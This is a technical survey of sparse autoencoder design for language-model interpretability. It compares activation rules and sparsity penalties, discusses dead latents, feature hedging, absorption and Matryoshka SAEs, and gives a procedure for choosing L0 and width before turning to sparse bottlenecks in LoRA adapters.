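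JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents reconstructed the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B better than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. Five raters judged 405 latents without knowing which type of SAE each came from, and found the three types similarly interpretable. In an automated test, a language model predicted JumpReLU activations slightly better than Gated ones, but scores varied much more within each type than between types.

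JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents, or fewer than 80 per SAE. The coefficient $\lambda$ still sets L0 only indirectly. *Jumping Ahead* suggests fixing this by penalising the squared relative difference between the number of active latents and a target.

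A January 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a smoother variant, which replaces the count with $\sum_i \tanh(c\, z_i \|d_i\|)$. Each term rises with small values and then levels off, so a very large latent adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly large one. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking $z_i$ and scaling up $d_i$ to compensate.

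### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK sets the number of active latents directly, with no penalty at all:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e(x - b_d)), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

TopK requires choosing $k$ instead of tuning $\lambda$, and it avoids L1 shrinkage. On GPT-2 small and models of the GPT-4 family, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that TopK reconstructed better than L1 at the same L0, and that the gap widened as the number of latents grew. The TopK latents also seemed more specific. Descriptions made of simple word patterns captured a share of activations over 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision.

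Reconstruction scores can make an SAE look better than it is. A common score compares the damage from inserting the SAE's output with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By this measure, a TopK SAE with 16 million latents preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance at the layer it replaced. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

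TopK has two faults: it activates $k$ latents on every token, however simple or complex the token is, and it overfits to $k$. Allowing a few more latents after training improves reconstruction a little, but allowing many more makes it worse. Training on two values of $k$ at once, with the loss $L(k) + L(4k)/8$, largely fixes the overfitting but makes reconstruction at the original $k$ slightly worse.

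*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) addresses the fixed count by pooling the latents of all $n$ inputs in a training batch and keeping the $n \times k$ largest. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch has two inputs, with pre-activations (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.7, 0.6). TopK keeps two latents for each input, including the weak 0.1. BatchTopK keeps only 0.9 for the first input and all three latents for the second. After training, the SAE instead applies a single threshold to every latent, so that the result for one input doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. This threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest value kept in each batch.

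The number of active latents per token in one of Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs ranged from one to more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every $k$ but did less damage to the model's predictions only at $k$ = 16, the smallest value tested. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure BatchTopK's interpretability, but they expect it to be similar to TopK's.

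### Hoyer density

A penalty can also avoid shrinkage by ignoring scale. For a vector $v$ with $n$ entries, the Hoyer density is

$$H(v) = \frac{\|v\|_1 / \|v\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|v\|_2$ is the ordinary length. The density is 0 when one entry is nonzero and 1 when all are equally large. For (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) it is 0.4, and dividing the vector by ten doesn't change that, so neither shrinkage nor the scaling loophole can lower the penalty. If the vector has a fixed length, plain L1 does the same job, because $\|v\|_2$ is constant.

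*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) applies this penalty to autoencoders whose latents are each the product of two weighted sums of the input. It computes each latent's density over all the inputs in a batch. This encourages each latent to be active on few inputs, but doesn't guarantee that any particular input has few active latents.

On a small Qwen model, the penalty reduced the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making the reconstruction worse. A latent with equal values on a share $p$ of inputs and zero elsewhere has a density of about $\sqrt{p}$, so this drop is comparable to a latent going from being active on 36% of inputs to 4%. Even with a stronger penalty, about 2% of the latents remained dense. Because these latents have no cut-off, their small values approach zero without reaching it, so L0 is not a useful measure for them.

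### Dead latents

A dead latent never becomes active, and training normally can't revive it because a ReLU has no slope below zero and a latent that TopK doesn't select has no effect on the loss. A February 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread attributes many dead latents to the L1 penalty, which can turn latents off before they have learned a useful direction.

The share of dead latents grows with width. Templeton and colleagues found about 2% dead latents in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million, which left the largest with only about 12 million working latents. TopK alone doesn't prevent this. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, up to 90% of latents died in some runs without countermeasures.

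Detecting dead latents means recording when each one was last active. Both of these studies counted a latent as dead if it had been inactive for 10 million tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a window of 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral, a larger model. A short window detects dead latents early, but it can also count latents for rare factors as dead.

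Recording how often each latent is active is more informative than sorting latents into dead and alive. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, found that apparently dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive. These latents were most common when L0 was low. This suggests that training had settled on a poor solution, which the standard repair did not prevent.

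The older repair is resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. The standard repair for TopK SAEs is an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents on whatever the active ones have missed. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and treat it as a fixed target.
2. Among the dead latents, select those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
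3. Decode these latents alone to get $\hat{e}$, an estimate of the error.
4. Add $\alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|^2$ to the loss, typically with $\alpha$ = 1/32.

Dead latents then receive a gradient and can learn directions that the SAE lacks. Together with an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder, this loss kept the share of dead latents to 7% in the SAE with 16 million latents. Researchers still use the loss, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to a system in which several layers of a language model share one limit on the number of active latents.

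Other choices also reduce the number of dead latents. Gated SAEs no longer needed resampling once their L1 penalty accounted for the length of the decoder directions, and JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without any method for reviving them. Anthropic's variant of JumpReLU adds a small penalty on latents that fall below their threshold, which gives them a gradient towards becoming active again. This penalty could suit a bottleneck trained only on a task, which has no reconstruction error for an auxiliary loss to use.

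### Adding a soft penalty to TopK

TopK gives a latent no reason to stay quiet on inputs where it narrowly misses selection. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, add a penalty for this, so that latents become more selective. They apply it to $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, the activations before TopK selects from them, and test two versions:

- The off-support L1 penalty is the sum of the activations that TopK then discards. It leaves the selected latents alone and so avoids shrinking them.
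- The ratio penalty is $\|a\|_1 / \|a\|_2$, the quantity at the heart of the Hoyer density, computed here for each input. It concentrates the code in a few large latents.

Both versions ignore any latent that TopK didn't select for any input in the batch. Such a latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so the penalty would only push it further towards zero. In one comparison, removing this exemption raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

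They trained SAEs on the outputs of three vision models and measured interpretability in two ways. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, giving more weight to strong activations. Class purity is the share of those images that belong to the latent's most common class. These are the results on the ImageNet photographs with $k$ = 32, in the order plain TopK / off-support L1 / ratio:

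| Vision model | Variance explained | Monosemanticity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.775 / 0.774 / 0.777 | 0.498 / 0.526 / 0.503 | 0.220 / 0.278 / 0.232 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.774 / 0.774 / 0.775 | 0.586 / 0.594 / 0.586 | 0.285 / 0.310 / 0.286 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.776 / 0.780 / 0.800 | 0.346 / 0.474 / 0.414 | 0.244 / 0.384 / 0.310 |

The off-support penalty improved both interpretability measures in every setting and barely reduced reconstruction quality, but how much the measures improved depended heavily on the model. An L1 penalty on all the activations, including the selected ones, reduced reconstruction quality much more.

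The ratio penalty improved interpretability less but made the SAE less sensitive to $k$. The SAE reconstructed better than plain TopK when $k$ was lower than in training, and its error stayed almost flat when $k$ was higher, while plain TopK's error rose. The penalty tended to increase the number of dead latents.

Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its monosemanticity score on separate validation images, which favours the new methods on that measure. Class purity is a useful second check because it uses human labels, but it can underrate a good latent. For example, a latent that responds to fur should be active on many classes of animal. The experiments cover only vision models and don't test whether the latents control anything.

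### The geometry that each rule assumes

Activation rules also differ in which factors they can find. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a latent can be monosemantic only if the region of input space where it is active matches the region its factor occupies.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a factor only if a flat boundary separates that factor from all the others. The same is true of a BatchTopK latent after training, when the SAE uses a threshold. A TopK latent is active when its value is among the k largest, so its active region is a set of pyramids, and it can isolate factors that lie at different angles even when a flat boundary can't. But k is the same for every input, so TopK suits only factors that all have the same number of dimensions.

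They tested the first limitation on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a factor. Some clusters lay near the origin and others further out, so any half-plane that contained an inner cluster also contained part of another. They measured each latent's F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active on all of a factor's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 for an outer cluster but no more than about 0.5 for an inner one. TopK latents had similar, fairly low scores on both.

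The second test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an alternative called SpaDE, which gives each latent a point in input space, called a prototype, and activates the latents whose prototypes are nearest to the input. Its best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, it had the most monosemantic latents for all ten image classes.

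All these experiments use factors that exclude one another, such as nouns and verbs or different classes of image. Superposition concerns factors that can occur together and add up, and a flat boundary suits those better. SpaDE instead assumes that distance separates the factors, and it may split a factor into special cases if the code is too sparse. Even so, the results suggest that one SAE's latents may not be a complete list of factors. If an expected factor is missing, training a second SAE with a different activation rule may reveal it.

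### Which penalty suits which case

| Case | Reasonable choice | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Every input should have the same number of active latents | TopK with the auxiliary loss | Dead latents, overfitting to $k$ |
| Inputs vary in complexity and the average L0 is fixed | BatchTopK | Latents that almost never fire when L0 is low |
| Each latent needs its own threshold | JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | Very frequent latents, width of the training window |
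| TopK latents respond to loosely related inputs | TopK with off-support L1 | Evidence from vision models only |
| The number of active latents may change after training | TopK with the ratio penalty, or training on two values of $k$ | More dead latents with the ratio penalty |
| Latents have no cut-off at zero | Hoyer density | Latents that stay dense |
| Factors exclude one another and form clusters | SpaDE | Factors split into special cases |
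| An existing system already uses L1 | Decoder directions of length 1, or a penalty weighted by their length | Shrinkage, dead latents |

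## Setting the width and the number of active latents

Every sparsity penalty leaves two numbers to choose: the width, which is the total number of latents, and L0, which is the average number active per input. Lowering L0 can make latents purer while making reconstruction somewhat worse, but below a certain point it makes them less pure, because an SAE that can activate too few latents packs several factors into each one. Factors also get mixed when the width is too small. If it is too large, general latents can fail to activate on some inputs where their factor is present.

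### Why a code can be too sparse

Suppose factor A appears alone in 40% of inputs, A and B appear together in another 40%, and the rest contain neither. Both factors have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If the SAE has one latent for A and one for B but can activate only one at a time, it misses a factor whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent toward B, so that its direction contains 0.4 of B for every 0.6 of A, raises the error to 0.31 when A is alone but lowers it to 0.08 when both are present. The average error falls to 0.15.

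Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, use this example to show that mixing lowers squared error when L0 is too low. The error falls further, to zero, if the first latent stays on A and the second points halfway between A and B, but then no latent stands for B.

They also prove a general version for TopK SAEs whose encoder and decoder share weights and have no biases. If some inputs contain more factors than the SAE can activate latents, tilting the latents slightly away from the true directions lowers the error. Unlike the local minima described earlier, this problem can't be fixed by better optimisation, because the true solution has a higher loss than the tilted one.

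The test used artificial data with five factors, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One factor was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise independent. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five factors. Another SAE had an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. It started at the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four factors each came to include part of the factor correlated with them all.

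When the correlation was negative, those latents picked up a negative amount of the shared factor. With no correlation, there was no mixing. The proof doesn't explain either result, since it predicts positive mixing whenever factors occur together. The biases it leaves out may account for the difference. The negative case matters for language, where most topics rarely occur together. For instance, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

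A larger test used 50 factors with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every factor. At 18 it mixed some factors but still had many correct latents, and at 5 every latent was wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE from the true factor directions and also limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents.

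This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lowest curve. Below the true L0, such a plot would rank an SAE that mixes factors above a perfect one. Much of the evidence for Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs comes from these comparisons, which show which method reconstructs best but not which finds the most factors.

### Why L0 should come down rather than go up

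An SAE that starts with too many active latents can recover, but one that starts with too few may not. On the 50-factor data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 and another whose L0 rose from 2 to 11. Both reached 11 after 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct factors, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

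They suggest that a low L0 drives training into a local minimum because the mixed latents are the best solution under that limit. Excess latents don't push training towards one particular wrong solution in the same way. The experiment used only one artificial dataset, but it gives a good reason not to start with a very sparse code and relax it later.

### A diagnostic that needs no labels

The true L0 of a real model is unknown, but mixing leaves a trace in the decoder. If many latents absorb a little of the same factor, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the mean absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions:

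$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Suppose two unit-length directions would be perpendicular, except that each has a component of 0.3 along the same third factor. Their cosine is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. Without the absolute value, negative mixing would cancel out positive mixing.

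Computing the diagnostic involves scaling every decoder direction to length 1, multiplying the matrix of directions by its transpose, and averaging the absolute values above the diagonal of the product. The calculation needs no labels or further data, but using it requires several SAEs trained at different values of L0, because a single value of $c_{\text{dec}}$ means little. Even random directions have an average absolute cosine of about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.017 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream.

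On the 50-factor data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. It was still roughly lowest there when the researchers represented the 50 factors in only 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. Such a plateau may also indicate a good value.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier recognises a concept from a few latents. Plotted against L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum for Llama. For layer 5 of Gemma, it rose steeply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, so the minimum was not very informative. In both models the elbow, the point just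 before the steep rise, was at an L0 of about 200, where probing also worked best.

In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs are commonly too sparse, because most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

A single L0 can also be too low for some latents and too high for others. The researchers projected activations from layer 12 onto the decoder directions and plotted how often each value occurred. Strong mixing spreads these values widely around zero. At an L0 of 750 the central peak was narrower than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a large hump also appeared at high values. They suspect that some latents had improved while others had become more mixed. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, kept its probing performance much better than BatchTopK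 did at high L0.

The diagnostic is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at picking the best one. Its theoretical justification assumes that the factors are perpendicular, but real factors may point in similar directions because their meanings are related. The diagnostic is most useful where no labelled tests exist, as with models of biology or chemistry.

### Hedging when there are too few latents

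A narrow code causes mixing for much the same reason as a low L0. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, name the effect and study it in the smallest possible case, an SAE with one latent and data with two factors. Ideally the latent would represent the more common factor and ignore the other one. Whether it did so depended on how the factors were related:

| The less common factor is | The latent learns | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
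|---|---|---|
| Independent of the common one | The common factor only | No correction needed |
| Present only with the common one | The common factor plus some of the other | None |
| More likely with the common one, but sometimes alone | The common factor plus some of the other | Can remove the mixing |
| Less likely with the common one | The common factor minus some of the other | None |

The L1 penalty helps only if mixing makes the latent active on more inputs. Mixing adds no activations when the less common factor never occurs alone or when the mixing is negative. With a latent for each factor, the SAE learned both correlated pairs correctly.

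Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent's decoder direction included part of a factor that now has its own latent, training should remove that part. Their score is how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions.

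In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a single added latent came to represent links to CSS style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. In a comparison of widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, and some remained even at the largest width. Very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but width mattered much more.

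A bottleneck with a few dozen latents is therefore almost certain to hedge. A well-chosen L0 limits the hedging. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-factor data, the latents were purest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active factors among the 25 most common. The decoder diagnostic was also lowest there. But even at this L0, the latents contained traces of the 25 factors that had no latent of their own.

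These experiments all use reconstruction error. A bottleneck trained on a task may behave differently. However, in the earlier example, a neuron predicts the next word better by responding to two factors, which suggests that such a bottleneck can have the same problem. For a small code, it is safer to describe a latent as one factor plus whatever tends to occur with it, until a test separates them.

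The best L0 for a small code may also depend on its use. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses latents to adjust estimates of causal effects for differences between texts. With 128 latents, keeping fewer of them active generally made the estimates more accurate and let the analysis retain more data, but keeping more active improved coverage, the share of confidence intervals that contain the true value.

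### Splitting when there are many latents

More latents reduce hedging, but they also let the SAE divide a general factor into special cases, which is called feature splitting. A narrow SAE may have one latent for punctuation, while a wider one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One of its latents responded to tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that begin with a capital "L".

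To detect splitting, they trained a classifier for the general factor on its best latent, then added latents one at a time. They counted a split whenever an added latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

Splitting isn't always a problem. The two "L" latents are easy to recognise, and whether one or two is better depends on the purpose. But if the model uses the general factor, splitting it into special cases hides that. Splitting also makes the number of latents a poor estimate of the number of factors. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work in which only a third of the latents in an SAE twice as wide as another represented new concepts.

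### Absorption and the missing word "short"

Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting because the general latent remains and still looks monosemantic, even though it no longer activates on some inputs that a more specific latent now covers.

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption with a spelling task because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict that letter from the model's activations. They then looked for SAE latents that also identified the letter, but no SAE did this as well as the probe.

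One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on the token "short", though both the probe and the model handled that token correctly. A latent that responded to variants of the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it was about five times as active on this token, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter.

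Ablation confirmed that the model relied on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent. Setting this latent to zero affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

A small example shows why sparsity favors this. Suppose factor A is "starts with S" and factor B is "is the word 'short'", so B never occurs without A. Both factors have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. Suppose also that 20% of inputs are other words that start with S and 5% are "short".

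| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | A; B | A; A + B |
| Code for another S word | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Average L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the second latent takes over more of A. Their proof doesn't close the scaling loophole. Weighting the penalty by the length of each decoder direction does close it, but the penalty is still lower with absorption (0.27) than without it (0.30).

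Absorption also occurs in TopK SAEs, which don't use an L1 penalty. There, it frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent something else. It can also occur when B usually, but not always, implies A. In an artificial test in which B occurred without A 5% of the time, the latent for A was still active when both were present, but its value dropped from 1.00 to 0.67.

The absorption rate is the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but on which no latent for the letter activates and one other latent clearly carries the letter information. This probably underestimates the problem, since it misses cases in which a latent for the letter is weakened but still active, or in which several other latents carry the information together. The measure also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token. Absorption occurred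 in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and its rate rose with width and with sparsity.

In the spelling results, sparser SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision (few wrong activations) but low recall (many missed cases), and denser SAEs the reverse. Precision and recall were best balanced at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below the 200 that the decoder diagnostic suggested. The two studies used different SAEs, and the spelling test scores one latent per letter while the probing tasks combine several. The best L0 also varied between letters, so no single value suits every factor.

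*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different error, in which a shared general direction replaces the specific ones, such as "fruit" replacing apple, banana and pear. When $k$ specific factors are active, using only the shared direction requires $k - 1$ fewer active latents but adds $\alpha^2$ to the squared error for each of the $k$ lost details, where $\alpha$ is the size of a detail. This lowers the total loss once the penalty coefficient exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. For two factors with details of size 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. A strong penalty can erase specific factors as well as leave gaps in general ones.

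Hedging and absorption require opposite changes in width, so it helps to tell them apart. Hedging adds some of another factor to both a latent's encoder and its decoder. Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction free of the specific factor but gives its encoder a negative weight on that factor, which switches the latent off when the factor is present.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, makes absorption expensive by requiring the early latents to work without the later ones. It divides the latents into nested groups of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and adds up a reconstruction error for each group:

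$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Suppose the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the general latent is silent on "short", the smallest group misses factor A there and its error rises. The later latent can no longer compensate for this.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents in five groups, the smallest with 2,048, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These are the results at an L0 of 40, compared with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs:

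| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the spelling task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

The Matryoshka latents also isolated concepts better. In one test, the researchers ablated the latents for one class and checked that only the classifier for that class got worse. Automated interpretability scores were about the same for Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which is consistent with gaps in a latent being easy to overlook with such scores. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most measures held steady or improved for Matryoshka but often declined for other designs.

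*SynthSAEBench* supports this using data whose true factors are known. It has 16,384 factors, many arranged in hierarchies, and recommends SAEs with only 4,096 latents. No SAE design recovered the factors perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched them best, both in direction and in when they were active, despite reconstructing their inputs poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed well but matched the factors poorly.

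The drawback is hedging, because the smallest group is effectively a narrow SAE. In the example, the general latent can lower the first group's error by including some of "short" in its direction. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller groups less weight, so that the positive mixing from hedging roughly cancels the negative encoder weights from absorption.

With five groups, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group worked well, so the weights were about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. This improved results on sparse probing, splitting and the isolation of concepts compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, while absorption stayed low. Results on a related test, which removes a misleading concept from a classifier, were better with higher weights, and the researchers couldn't explain why. One set of weights can't balance both effects for every latent.

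Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, instead learn explicit pairs of general and specific latents. Earlier methods look for pairs in which the specific latent is active only when the general one is. Cao and colleagues add a condition on how the two contribute to the reconstruction. Their SAE was much better than existing designs at finding such pairs and performed competitively on several standard benchmarks.

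### A penalty on directions that are easy to decompose

A latent may also combine several concepts that would be more useful separately. One way to check for this is to train a small second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. In earlier work, a meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns this check into a penalty. Let $\hat{d}_i$ be the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction $d_i$. The main SAE's loss then includes

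$$\lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{h} \sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each direction contributes more to the sum the better the meta-SAE reconstructs it, from almost nothing for a bad reconstruction to 1 for a perfect one. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps for the meta-SAE. The main SAE therefore keeps moving away from directions that are easy to build from shared parts.

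Levinson tested this on GPT-2 large with 20,480 latents, 1,800 meta-latents and an L0 of 64. The best setting was $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Compared with an identical SAE without the penalty:

- The average correlation between the activity of different latents, ignoring its sign, fell by 7.5%, far more than the variation between training runs.
- An automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. A language model received a description of each latent and had to distinguish real examples from altered ones.
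- Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Inserting the SAE into the model raised the model's loss by 3.1% instead of 2.5%.

The interpretability gain is real but small, and only 51.6% of matched latents improved. At $\lambda_2 = 1$ the penalty increased both the correlations and the reconstruction error, probably because it forced apart directions that are related in the model. On Gemma 2 9B, the interpretability score rose by 8.6% but the correlations showed no clear pattern, and the SAEs weren't fully trained.

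Individual cases are also mixed. The penalty gave separate latents to "too" as in "too hot" and "too" as in "me too", which had shared one latent. But the shared latent scored 0.727, and the two new ones scored 0.681 and 0.174. On Gemma, the penalty separated edible cookies from browser cookies but divided the browser sense between two similar latents, which looks like ordinary splitting. Levinson didn't measure absorption, so a Matryoshka SAE is the better-supported choice when gaps in general latents are the main concern.

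### An order of work

1. **Fix the width first.** The best L0 depends on it, and a narrower code usually needs a lower one. If memory or the design of the bottleneck forces a small width, expect hedging.
2. **Start too dense.** For an SAE on a small language model, this means an L0 well above 200. In a code with 128 latents, it might mean 64.
3. **Lower L0 in separate runs.** Keep the width, data and activation rule the same, because each can change the decoder cosines. Lowering L0 within one run is possible, but the diagnostic responds slowly and it is easy to go too far. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso automated this successfully on artificial data but found that it needed a lot of tuning on language models.
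4. **Plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0.** Look for the elbow just before the steep rise at low L0. If the curve is flat above it, treat the whole flat range as possible and use other tests to choose within it.
5. **Repeat with several seeds.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used three per setting on language models and five on artificial data. Repetition shows whether the elbow is stable, and the same runs can later show whether the latents themselves recur.
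6. **Check some factors with known labels.** Measure recall as well as precision, and look at the inputs a latent misses. If a specific latent is active on those inputs, try a Matryoshka SAE. If the latent's direction contains a correlated factor, try a wider code.
7. **Repeat the search after any change of width or design.** An elbow found for one SAE may not apply to the next.

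## Putting the bottleneck in a fine-tuning adapter

A sparse bottleneck inside a fine-tuning adapter restricts only what fine-tuning changes, because the original model stays frozen and its existing abilities don't pass through the adapter. The standard adapter already has a narrow layer that could serve as the bottleneck, but that layer's latent dimensions have no fixed meaning.

### Why LoRA latents have no meaning of their own

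LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation, the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

The matrix $A$ turns the input $x$ into $r$ latents, $B$ turns the latents into a change in the output, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In one test on GPT-3, a rank-1 adapter turned questions into database queries with 73.4% accuracy, compared with 73.5% at rank 64. Hu, Shen and colleagues don't expect such low ranks to work for some tasks, such as learning a new language.

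LoRA's bottleneck is narrow but not sparse, since nearly all its latents are nonzero on every token. It also has the rotation problem in its most general form. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning on LoRAs* that the two factorisations give exactly the same fine-tuned model. Suppose one latent of a rank-2 adapter responds to French text and adds the direction $b_1$, while the other responds to code and adds $b_2$. If the latents are (2, 0) on a French sentence, the adapter adds $2b_1$. Let $M$ replace the two latents with their sum and their difference. The latents become (2, 2) and their directions become $(b_1+b_2)/2$ and $(b_1-b_2)/2$. The adapter still adds $2b_1$, but both latents now respond to both French and code.

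*Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) argues that knowing fine-tuning needs few dimensions doesn't tell you which directions matter for behaviour. When Hu, Shen and colleagues compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 trained on the same model, only the strongest direction overlapped substantially. They suspect that many of the others are mostly noise.

### Adapters with one latent per matrix

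At rank 1, $M$ is a single number, so the latent is fixed except for its scale and sign. What a trained adapter adds can also lie mostly along one direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that trained LoRA layers added on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On most tasks, almost all the vectors lay along a single line.

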